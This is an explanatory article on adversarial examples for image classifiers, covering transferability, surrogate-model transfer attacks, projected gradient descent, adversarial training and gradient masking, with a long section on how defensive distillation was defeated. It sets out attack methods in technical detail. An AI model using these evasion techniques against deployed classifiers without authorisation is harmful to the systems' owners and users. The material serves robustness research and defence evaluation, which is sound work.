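# Transferability of adversarial examples: why a robust defence must stop it, and how attacks through a surrogate model work

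## Adversarial examples and the attacker's access to a model

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly tell the copies from the originals, but AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, labelled the copies as ostriches.

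An example made to fool one model often fools another model trained for the same task. This tendency, called transferability, helps an attacker who cannot inspect the model they want to fool (the target model). They can make an example that fools a different model, one they can inspect fully (the surrogate model), and submit it to the target. Carlini and Wagner (2016) argue in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that any defence must break transferability. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and the standard definitions come from that work.

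### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers $x$, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one, and puts out a label. On the way, a neural network computes one raw score for each possible class. These scores are the logits, which Carlini and Wagner write as $Z(x)$, and they can take any value. The softmax function turns them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

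$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

People treat the softmax outputs as probabilities, and the label is the class with the largest output. With logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox, softmax gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the label is cat.

The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the network's output is for an image $x$ with correct label $y$, where $\theta$ is the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. For the cat image, this loss is 0.42. If a small change to the image moved the logits to 1.2, 1.9 and 0.1, the probability of cat would drop to 0.30, the loss would rise to 1.21 and the predicted label would change to dog.

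An attacker raises the loss by changing the input $x$ while keeping the parameters $\theta$ fixed, whereas training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss. The attacker can use the input gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can also compute this gradient with little computation, provided that the attacker has the parameters.

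### How large a change counts

Without a limit on the change the problem is trivial, since anyone can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget ε and a norm, a way of measuring the size of the difference between the altered image $x'$ and the original $x$. Two norms dominate:

$$\|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} \qquad\qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|$$

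The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single value, so a budget of ε lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε at once. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers often rescale this to the range from 0 to 1. On this scale, a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 4 brightness steps.

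The L∞ and L2 norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Moving all of them by 4/255 gives an L∞ distance of 0.016 and an L2 distance of about 6.1, while switching a single value from fully off to fully on gives a distance of 1 under both. Neither norm matches human perception exactly, and Carlini and Wagner decline to name a best one. A robustness figure means little unless it is reported with the norm and the budget.

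Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong labels. Older security literature used "targeted" to mean an attack on particular inputs or users, so *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls targeted attacks "error-specific" and untargeted ones "error-generic".

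### Projected gradient descent

If the loss changed linearly with the pixel values, the most damaging change within an L∞ budget of ε would be to raise every value with a positive gradient by ε and lower every value with a negative gradient by ε. Only the sign of each gradient entry would matter, because the budget limits each value separately. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a single-step attack called the fast gradient sign method. They tested it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a large budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an undefended neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

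Real loss functions bend, so a direction that is right at the original image may be wrong a little further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Its update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

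Here $x^t$ is the attempt after $t$ steps, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, and Π is projection, which returns the attempt to the nearest permitted point. Under an L∞ budget, this means clipping each value whose change exceeds the budget. An attacker with a target label replaces $y$ with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for the target label.

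One step on three pixel values illustrates how all the parts work. The budget is 4 brightness steps and α is 2. The search began at a random point within the budget, as it often does, so the current attempt already differs from the original.

| | Value A | Value B | Value C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 120 | 60 | 254 |
| Current attempt | 123 | 59 | 254 |
| Input gradient | 0.8 | −0.03 | 0.2 |
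| After a step of 2 | 125 | 57 | 256 |
| After projection | 124 | 57 | 255 |

Value A reaches 125, which is over the budget's limit of 124, so the attack sets it back to 124. Value B moves down by the full 2, to 57, although its gradient is tiny. Value C reaches 256, which is within the budget, but an image can't hold a value above 255, so the attack sets it to 255. The attack then computes a new gradient at (124, 57, 255) and repeats the process.

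Smaller steps work better against the model that supplies the gradients. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared the two approaches on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with a budget of 16/255. The single step fooled the network on 49.2% of images, while ten steps of 1.6/255 fooled it on 99.6%. They allow 300 steps for targeted attacks, which are harder.

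### Training against the attack

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training of the model. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the permitted change δ that most increases the loss on a given image. The outer minimization is the trainer's search for parameters that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over images and their labels. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of training images and then makes an ordinary parameter update on the altered batch.

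If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted change to that image can fool the model. PGD can't guarantee this, because it only searches for the maximum and may miss it. To probe how often this might happen, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. There could still be rare points with higher loss that the search never reached.

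Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, and when an attack fails on an image, a different change might still cause an error. The accuracy left after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack may lower it. The best model that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks.

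### What the attacker can reach

PGD as described needs the target model's parameters, which the owner of a commercial service does not release. Attacks are therefore classified by what the attacker can get from the target.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker takes from the target | What the attacker needs besides |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Parameters and gradients | Nothing |
| Query, with scores | Probabilities or logits for many submitted inputs | A rough idea of the task |
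| Query, with labels only | The bare label for many submitted inputs | A rough idea of the task |
| Transfer | No parameters or gradients; often no answers either | A surrogate model for the same task |

White-box attackers are the strongest because they know the model's parameters and can also do everything other attackers can. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) justifies studying white-box attacks as a test against the worst case. It describes black-box attacks, made with little or no knowledge of the system, as the most practical. It places gray-box attacks between the two, such as those by an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

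A query attacker has no access to the target's gradient and must estimate it from the target's answers, by submitting an image, changing it slightly and submitting it again. The target's owner can charge for these queries, cap them or look for suspicious runs of near-identical images. Wang and colleagues note that a transfer attacker needs no interaction with the target while making the example. The first image the target receives from this attacker can therefore be the finished adversarial example.

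*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) lists only modest requirements for an attacker who trains a surrogate from scratch: knowledge of the general task and the properties of the data, plus a reference dataset. It lists perfect knowledge of the target's whole processing pipeline as a requirement for white-box attacks. Biggio and Roli object to the phrase "zero knowledge" for attacks that need the least knowledge. Someone who attacks an animal classifier knows that it takes in pixels and that it learned from pictures of animals, which is already a good deal to build on.

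Some transfer attackers query the target model to label the surrogate's training data. This is still a transfer attack as long as they use the surrogate's gradients to craft the adversarial example, but the queries make it less secret.

A transfer attack needs less access to the target than a white-box attack, but it is less reliable. The attacker crafts the example to fool the surrogate, and whether it also fools the target depends on luck and skill. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy under white-box attack, but more than 64% when Mądry and colleagues attacked it by transfer.

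### How researchers noticed the carry-over

The first experiment came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked malicious-PDF detectors that counted keywords in a file's structure. An attacker could add keywords but not safely remove them, because removal tends to corrupt the file, so the experiment limited the number of additions. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could almost always get a malicious file past a linear classifier with 5 to 10 additions. The attack followed the gradient and projected back into the permitted range, much as PGD does.

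They then tested an attacker who knew which features the detector used and what type of classifier it was, but not its parameters or training data. This attacker trained a surrogate on 100 files labelled by the target, a fifth as many as the target was trained on. Evasion succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge. Training on the files' true labels worked about as well, so the attacker had little need to query the target. Biggio and Roli later called this the first demonstration that adversarial examples transfer, though they noted that the surrogate and target used the same learning algorithm and differed only in their training data.

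Szegedy and colleagues found the effect later in 2013 while trying to understand what neural networks learn. They expected the smallest change that could flip a label to be an accident of one training run. To check, they split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves, trained a network on each, and tested examples made on one network against the other. When the changes were just large enough to fool the first network, 5.9% of the examples fooled the second. Random noise of about the same strength caused 2.4% errors, so the effect was real but small. When they enlarged the same changes by about 40% on average, the second network got 43% wrong, compared with 2.7% for noise of matching strength, even though the two networks shared no training images.

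A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues reported that models fooled by the same adversarial example often give it the same wrong label. They made examples on a deep network and tested them on a much simpler classifier, a single softmax layer. When both models misclassified an example, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Independent errors would not match this often, and this result started the search for a common cause.

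In nearly all of this work, the surrogate, the target or both were neural networks. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested whether adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of learning algorithm. They trained a neural network, a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same MNIST digits, made adversarial examples on each, and tested them on all the others. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made on the logistic regression. The attack used a large perturbation, 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 or about 64 of 255 brightness steps, on images that are close to pure black and white. This pair of algorithms was also favourable to the attacker; results varied widely across pairs, and the neural network was the hardest of the five to fool with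 examples made on another model.

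## The argument that a robust defence must stop transfer

Carlini and Wagner argued that a robust defence must break transferability. Otherwise, an attacker could create adversarial examples on a model that is easy to attack and submit them to the defended one. They made this argument in a single sentence of a paper that tested defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The paper appeared in the same year that Papernot and colleagues showed transfer between different learning algorithms.

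The sentence leaves some steps unstated. Let T be the target model and S a surrogate for the same task.

1. An attacker can find adversarial examples for S within the budget ε.
2. Some of these examples also fool T.
3. T is robust on an image only if it labels every permitted version of that image correctly.
4. The examples that fool T are permitted versions of their originals, so T is not robust on those images.
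5. It follows that if T is robust, no example that any attack makes on any surrogate within ε can fool it.

The attacker can nearly always find a suitable S, since the defender controls only T. Anyone with data for the task can train an undefended model and attack it with full access to its gradients.

The definition of robustness in step 3 also does not depend on where an altered image comes from. A permitted change that makes T give a wrong label counts against T whether the attacker found it with T's gradients, with another model's gradients or by luck.

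### The argument as an inequality

Write $B_\varepsilon(x)$ for the set of all images within the budget of $x$, and $A_S(x)$ for the image that attack $A$ makes from $x$ on surrogate $S$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x_i)}\mathbb{1}\left[T(x')=y_i\right]\;\;\le\;\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[T(A_S(x_i))=y_i\right]$$

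The left side is T's robust accuracy, the fraction of images for which T classifies every permitted version correctly. The right side is T's accuracy on the transferred examples. The minimum over all permitted versions of an image cannot exceed the value at $A_S(x_i)$, because $A_S(x_i)$ is one of them. This holds for each image, so it also holds for the average.

The proof uses no property of S or A, so the bound holds for every surrogate and every attack that keeps to the budget. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues make the same point about loss instead of accuracy in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). Any attack gives a lower bound on the expected loss under the worst permitted change. They call the difference between that worst-case loss and the loss a particular attack achieves the model's "obscurity" to the attack.

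A white-box attack is the case S = T, in which the attacker uses the target itself as the surrogate. A perfect search on T would find the worst permitted version of every image, which would make the two sides of the inequality equal. A perfect search on a different model finds the worst version for that model, which T may still label correctly. More computation therefore tightens the bound from a white-box attack but may not tighten the bound from a transfer attack.

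An evaluator can combine results from several surrogates and attacks image by image, counting an image as robust only if T labels it correctly under all of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends this over reporting only the most successful attack.

The argument requires only that the transferred examples stay within the budget that the defence claims. Transfer studies often allow larger changes, and their results depend heavily on the size of the change. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran seven attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 and submitted the examples to three other undefended image classifiers. The best attack fooled them on 71.9% of images on average at a budget of 16/255, but on only 14.3% at 4/255. Success with examples made at 16/255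 doesn't refute a defence's claim to be robust at 4/255.

The attack must also be measured in the norm that the defence's claim uses. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that claims to resist L2 changes of up to 1.5. An attacker who fools it with L∞ changes below 0.1 may have shown that the defence is of little practical use, but has not refuted the claim unless the L2 changes are also within 1.5. If a defence names no budget, researchers can measure robustness as the average distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. A transferred example then gives an upper bound on the minimum distance for the image it was made from.

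### A worked example

Suppose a defended model T labels 1,000 test images correctly. A direct PGD attack fools it on 5 of them, which leaves 99.5% accuracy. The attacker then trains an ordinary undefended model for the same task, runs PGD on that model within the same budget, and submits the 1,000 resulting images to T. T mislabels 600 of them, which leaves 40% accuracy.

Both percentages are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the lower one replaces the higher. If the 5 images from the direct attack are among the 600, the combined bound is 40%. If none of them are, T fails on 605 images and the bound is 39.5%. In either case, the direct attack missed adversarial examples within the budget for at least 595 images.

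That pattern suggests a problem with the white-box attack, which should never do worse than a transfer attack. Carlini and colleagues advise looking at the images on which only the transfer attack succeeded and working out why the white-box attack failed on them.

Published transfer rates often need converting before they can be used in the inequality. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues count an example only if both models label the original correctly and the altered version fools the surrogate. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 examples above had fooled the surrogate, including all 600 that fooled T. By this definition the transfer rate would be 600/800, or 75%, while T's accuracy over all the images would still be 40%.

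Transfer can also give the looser bound in real measurements. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with PGD examples generated on five different models at 4/255. They used only images that all the models labelled correctly before the attack.

| Model on which PGD made the examples | Images the target got wrong | Upper bound on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
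| Adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 93.2% |
| Adversarially trained Swin-B | 7.0% | 93.0% |
| Adversarially trained ViT-B | 7.4% | 92.6% |
| The target itself (white-box) | 32.2% | 67.8% |

All five bounds are correct, but anyone who tested only the undefended ResNet-50 would have thought the target almost invulnerable.

The target in the table is still a useful defence, even though it fails on about a third of the images. Few defences claim to hold on every image, so "breaking transferability" must allow some examples to get through. If a defence claims a robust accuracy of 60%, a transfer attack refutes the claim only by pushing accuracy below 60%. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues passes this check, since its accuracy was higher under transfer than under white-box attack.

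A defence can also limit its claim to certain attackers. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) aims to stop only transfer attacks from publicly available models. It must still stop transfer from every public surrogate, but its claim does not cover private surrogates or white-box attacks.

### Defences that reject inputs

Some defences refuse to label an input that looks suspicious. A refusal is neither a right nor a wrong label, so a definition of robustness needs a rule for counting it. One such rule is to count an attack as successful only if the defence accepts the altered image and mislabels it. The inequality still holds if "correct" is replaced by "correct or rejected" for altered images on both sides. Under this rule, a defence can stop transferred examples by rejecting them.

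The rule also gives a perfect score to a defence that rejects everything. Carlini and colleagues therefore also ask for accuracy on ordinary images, and a curve showing how it falls as the defence becomes stricter. In some settings a defence may reject images with harmless noise, while in others it must still label them and may reject only adversarial ones.

A high rejection rate on transferred examples does not show that a defence is robust, as Uesato and colleagues found with a detector for CIFAR-10. The detector rejected any image to which a model of ordinary images gave a low probability. They set the threshold so that it rejected 1% of ordinary images. It caught 99.7% of the adversarial examples that PGD made against the classifier alone, with a budget of 8/255.

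The classifier alone was in effect a surrogate for the classifier and detector together. When Uesato and colleagues changed the attack to optimise for both a wrong label and a high probability under the detector's model, the detector caught none of the examples at the same threshold.

### How often examples transfer

The inequality would hold even if adversarial examples never transferred, but its right side would stay high and we would learn little from it. Carlini and Wagner's warning matters in practice because transfer is common enough that a defence which does nothing about it will probably fail. This part of the argument rests on experiments. Carlini and Wagner cited transfer between models trained on different data, and from neural networks to random forests, which combine many decision trees.

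Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) later ran much larger experiments in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, testing nine attacks on 181 models, 18 of which served as surrogates. When surrogate and target were both undefended, the average error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.0% without an attack to 77.4% at a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet it rose from 24.2% to 57.4% at 4/255. The error rate depended heavily on the attack, ranging on CIFAR-10 from 9.3% for the weakest to 98.4% for the strongest.

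Transfer can be much rarer when the attacker has a small perturbation budget, a single surrogate and no method for improving transfer. In the experiments of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, plain PGD on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled the three other undefended classifiers on only 2.8% of images at 4/255. Such an attack may well fail even against a model with no defence.

Defended targets resist transfer better, as the argument implies. Fenaux and colleagues tested 66 defended CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks defences mainly by their accuracy under strong white-box attack. Adversarial examples from undefended surrogates raised the models' average error rate only from 12.3% to 14.8%. If a model's robust accuracy really is high, its accuracy under any transfer attack within the same budget must be at least as high.

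### Why stopping transfer is not enough

A robust model stops transfer, but stopping transfer doesn't prove that a model is robust, because accuracy on transferred examples is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Even when that bound is high, robust accuracy can be anywhere from zero up to it.

Uesato and colleagues studied a defence that resisted transferred examples but failed completely against a direct attack. It used a denoiser, a neural network that cleans each image before the classifier sees it, and had won a competition against more than 100 attackers who had no access to it. In their replication on ImageNet, with a budget of only 2/255, the defended model kept 75% accuracy on examples made on the undefended classifier, almost as high as its accuracy without an attack. When they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as one network, accuracy fell to 0%. The denoiser could remove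 changes aimed at the classifier alone, but the new attack found changes that still worked after the cleaning.

Much the same happened with a defence that resized and padded each image at random. It kept 36% accuracy on adversarial examples made using a set of 21 fixed versions of the model. When the attack followed the gradient averaged over many random choices, accuracy dropped to about 1%.

Stopping transfer does not prove that a model is robust, because two fragile models can have different weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a digit-recognition task on which two accurate models could each be fooled by small changes that did not affect the other. This disproved their hypothesis that if two models are accurate on a task and neither is robust, adversarial examples made on one will fool the other. If the hypothesis were true, a defender could establish that a target is robust by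 showing that examples made on just one accurate but fragile surrogate do not fool it.

Such a pair of fragile models, between which adversarial examples already fail to transfer, is consistent with Carlini and Wagner's argument. They argue that transfer must fail if a model is robust, which leaves open that it can fail for other reasons. The pair does show that robustness can't be inferred from a failure of transfer.

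The words "any attack" and "any surrogate" in step 5 also make robustness hard to establish in practice. One successful attack through one surrogate refutes a claim of robustness, but no number of failed attacks can establish it, because the next may succeed. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) attacked eight leading defences, several of which had been shown to resist transferred examples. Their best new attack fooled these defences 82% of the time on average by transfer alone.

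The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the choice of attack. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Fenaux and colleagues, the best attack through undefended surrogates raised the error rate of defended targets by 4.6 percentage points, while the best attack through a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained surrogates produce more transferable examples in general, but Fenaux and colleagues found that undefended surrogates worked better against undefended targets. Either way, a defender who tests only attacks through undefended surrogates risks missing the worst case.

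Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, conclude that testing a defence against every surrogate is infeasible and propose testing it against a sample. The sample should include at least one surrogate whose internal responses to the same inputs are similar to the target's, and at least one whose responses are very different. They expect similar surrogates to share more adversarial examples with the target, and include dissimilar ones to catch weaknesses that the similar ones miss. They suggest using five or more surrogates for better coverage, though this still leaves an unlimited number untested.

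Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker who can steal a close enough approximation of a model can use it to attack the original successfully whenever a white-box attacker could. A defence that resists transfer from independently trained models but fails under white-box attack is therefore safe only until someone can build such a copy.

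## Why a model can be hard to attack without being robust

PGD works only if the gradient leads towards higher loss. If a defence spoils the gradient, the attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist within the budget. This effect, called gradient masking, gives the model high accuracy under direct attack without making it robust. Transferred examples often expose it because the attacker computes them using a different model's gradient.

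A random forest, for example, has no gradient for an attack to follow, because its output changes only when the input crosses a threshold in one of its trees. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, trained a forest of 100 trees that labelled 97.1% of ordinary MNIST digits correctly. They ran the fast gradient sign method on a neural network, with a budget of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the resulting examples transferred to the forest at a rate of 99%.

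### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner made their argument about transfer while testing defensive distillation, which masks gradients in a less obvious way. Ordinary distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure to make the second one harder to attack. It relies on a softmax with an extra constant, the temperature $T$:

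$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

Ordinary softmax has $T = 1$. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between logits, which brings the probabilities closer together. The procedure has four steps, given here with $T = 100$, the highest temperature Papernot and colleagues tried.

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at $T = 100$.
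2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at $T = 100$, and record the probabilities. These are the soft labels. For a badly written 7, they might be 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at $T = 100$.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to stop the network from fitting its training images too tightly, so that its output would change more slowly around each image. They tested the defence with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, up to 112 of the 784 in an MNIST digit. They ran the attack on 100 digits, once for each of the nine wrong labels. It succeeded in 95.89% of these 900 attempts on the undefended network but only 0.45%, or four attempts, on the distilled one. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 87.89% to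 5.11%.

Distillation also shrank the gradients. The average size of the gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on the undefended network, and for 7,908 of them on the distilled network. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had become smoother, and they saw no clear way for an attacker who knew about the defence to adapt to it.

### How the gradient disappears

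They argued in part from a calculation that, for fixed logits, raising $T$ shrinks the derivative of every softmax output. But training changes the logits. In step 3 the logits are divided by 100 before the softmax, and the network can still match the soft labels by making its logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured the L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) and found a mean of 5.8 on an undistilled network and 482 on a distilled one. Step 4 removes the division, so these large logits go straight into the softmax.

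In a made-up example, a network has three classes, the correct label is A, and the loss is cross-entropy. The gradient of the loss with respect to each softmax input is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 for the correct class.

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits divided by 100 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Softmax | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.156 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
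| Logits without the division | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Softmax, exact | almost 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 5.1 × 10⁻¹³¹ |
| Softmax in 32-bit arithmetic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of the loss in 32-bit arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the probabilities of B and C round to 0 and that of A rounds to 1. Backpropagation multiplies the three gradient values, which are now all 0, by the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels, so the input gradient is 0 too. PGD then adds α times the sign of 0 to each pixel value, which leaves the image unchanged however many steps the attacker takes. Papernot and colleagues had run their experiments in 32-bit arithmetic.

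Changing the temperature does not move the boundaries between labels. Dividing every logit by 100 does not change which one is largest, so the distilled network gives every image the same label at $T = 1$ as at $T = 100$. Its robust accuracy is therefore the same at both temperatures, and an attacker can restore the division.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, did this with a version of the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used, with two smaller changes. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of digits, compared with 0.45% in the original test. It changed an average of 36.4 pixels, under the original limit of 112. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels. The higher success rate on the distilled network does not show that distillation makes a network weaker,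 because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but there is no sign that distillation protects a network either.

Rounding does not explain every failed attack. Zero gradients also block the fast gradient sign method at first, but *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reports that distillation still resists this method after the division by $T$. Carlini and Wagner could not explain the remaining resistance.

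### Margins and high-confidence examples

In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner built an attack that bypasses the softmax. To make a network give label $t$, it searches for the change δ that minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$, where

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the constant $c$ sets the weight on reaching label $t$ relative to that term. The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of $t$, so it is negative once the network classifies the input as $t$. Because $f$ uses the logits directly, the gradient can't vanish through a probability rounding to 0. If distillation makes the logits 100 times larger, $f$ grows by the same factor, and the attack's search for a good $c$ can compensate by choosing a smaller value.

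With κ = 0, this attack found an adversarial example for every image on the distilled networks. For randomly chosen target labels, the mean L2 distance from the original image was 2.2 on MNIST, compared with 1.76 for undistilled networks, and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.33. Distillation thus nearly doubled the distance on CIFAR-10, but 0.60 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is still less than 3 of 255 brightness steps per value. The distillation temperature had no visible effect, as its correlation with the mean distance was −0.05 across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100.

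The parameter κ sets how far the wrong label's logit must lead the others. Suppose the logit of $t$ is 9 and the highest other logit is 8, so the difference is 8 − 9 = −1. With κ = 0, $f$ is already at its minimum of 0, and widening the lead would not lower it. The remaining steps of the attack shrink the change to the image until the label only just flips. With κ = 20, $f$ is −1 and can still fall to −20, which it reaches when $t$ leads by 20. Under softmax, that lead makes $t$ about 485 million times as probable as the runner-up. Carlini and Wagner call the result a high-confidence adversarial example. It generally requires a larger change to the image.

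They expected such examples to transfer better, and tested this with two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. They made examples on one network, raising κ from 0 to 40, and ran them on the other. The transfer success rate rose linearly until κ = 20, then levelled off near 100%.

They then repeated the experiment with a distilled network as the target. They still generated the examples on an undefended network with normal gradients, so the target's vanished gradients did not hinder the attack. The success rate again reached 100%, but only at κ = 40, so distillation had made transfer harder without stopping it.

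Carlini and Wagner do not report how much the images had changed at κ = 40, so it is unclear whether the examples would fit within a given budget, or whether a person would still read the altered digits correctly. The result therefore doesn't bound robust accuracy for a stated budget. The original claim of 0.5% attack success also counted changed pixels, whereas this attack limits the L2 distance and may alter every pixel slightly. The direct attack that changed 36.4 pixels is therefore the better refutation of that claim. The transfer experiment also shows that an attacker could fool the distilled network without having its parameters or knowing why its gradients were zero.

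*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method. It attributes the success of transfer attacks to how readily adversarial examples transfer between models trained for the same task. It proposes a revised version and notes that other defences also mask gradients.

### A gradient that points the wrong way

A gradient can also mislead an attacker without being close to zero. Adversarial training with PGD takes a lot of computation on a dataset as large as ImageNet, so researchers at Google trained an Inception v3 network against a single-step attack instead. The network resisted such attacks well, and multi-step attacks transferred poorly between models, so the researchers concluded that it should also resist attackers without access to its parameters.

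Tramèr and colleagues tested that network and a second one, Inception ResNet v2, trained in the same way. Their attack was a variant of the fast gradient sign method that steps towards the label with the lowest predicted probability, with a budget of 16/256. The table gives the error rates.

| Target | No attack | Single step, direct | Single step, transferred from Inception v4 | Random step first, direct |
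|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% |

As expected, the direct attack does more damage than the transferred one to the undefended networks, but it does less to the adversarially trained networks. The trained Inception v3 appears almost immune to the direct attack, which adds only 4.6 percentage points to its ordinary error rate, but examples made on a network not used in its training add 14.3. Some other transferred attacks were more effective, and the worst case in a set of them reached 40.8%.

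The last column gives the clearest evidence of masking, because it shows that the network's gradient near the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. Tramèr and colleagues used half of the budget on a random step and then computed the gradient once, keeping the total budget the same. This raised the error rate of the trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%, which was higher than the 58.3% reached by an attack that took two gradient steps.

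Tramèr and colleagues trace this to the training objective. Adversarial training is supposed to minimise the highest loss within the budget, but single-step training minimises only the loss at the point where the step lands. A network can lower that loss by becoming robust, or by bending its loss function near each training image so that the step lands somewhere harmless while high-loss points remain elsewhere. They call the second solution a "degenerate" minimum.

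Along a single line through the image, the loss might rise for one brightness level to the left and then fall, while to the right it dips for one level and then climbs steadily to the edge of the budget. The gradient at the image points left, so a single step of 16 levels in that direction lands where the loss is low. If the attacker first moves a few levels to the right, past the dip, the gradient there points right, towards the higher loss.

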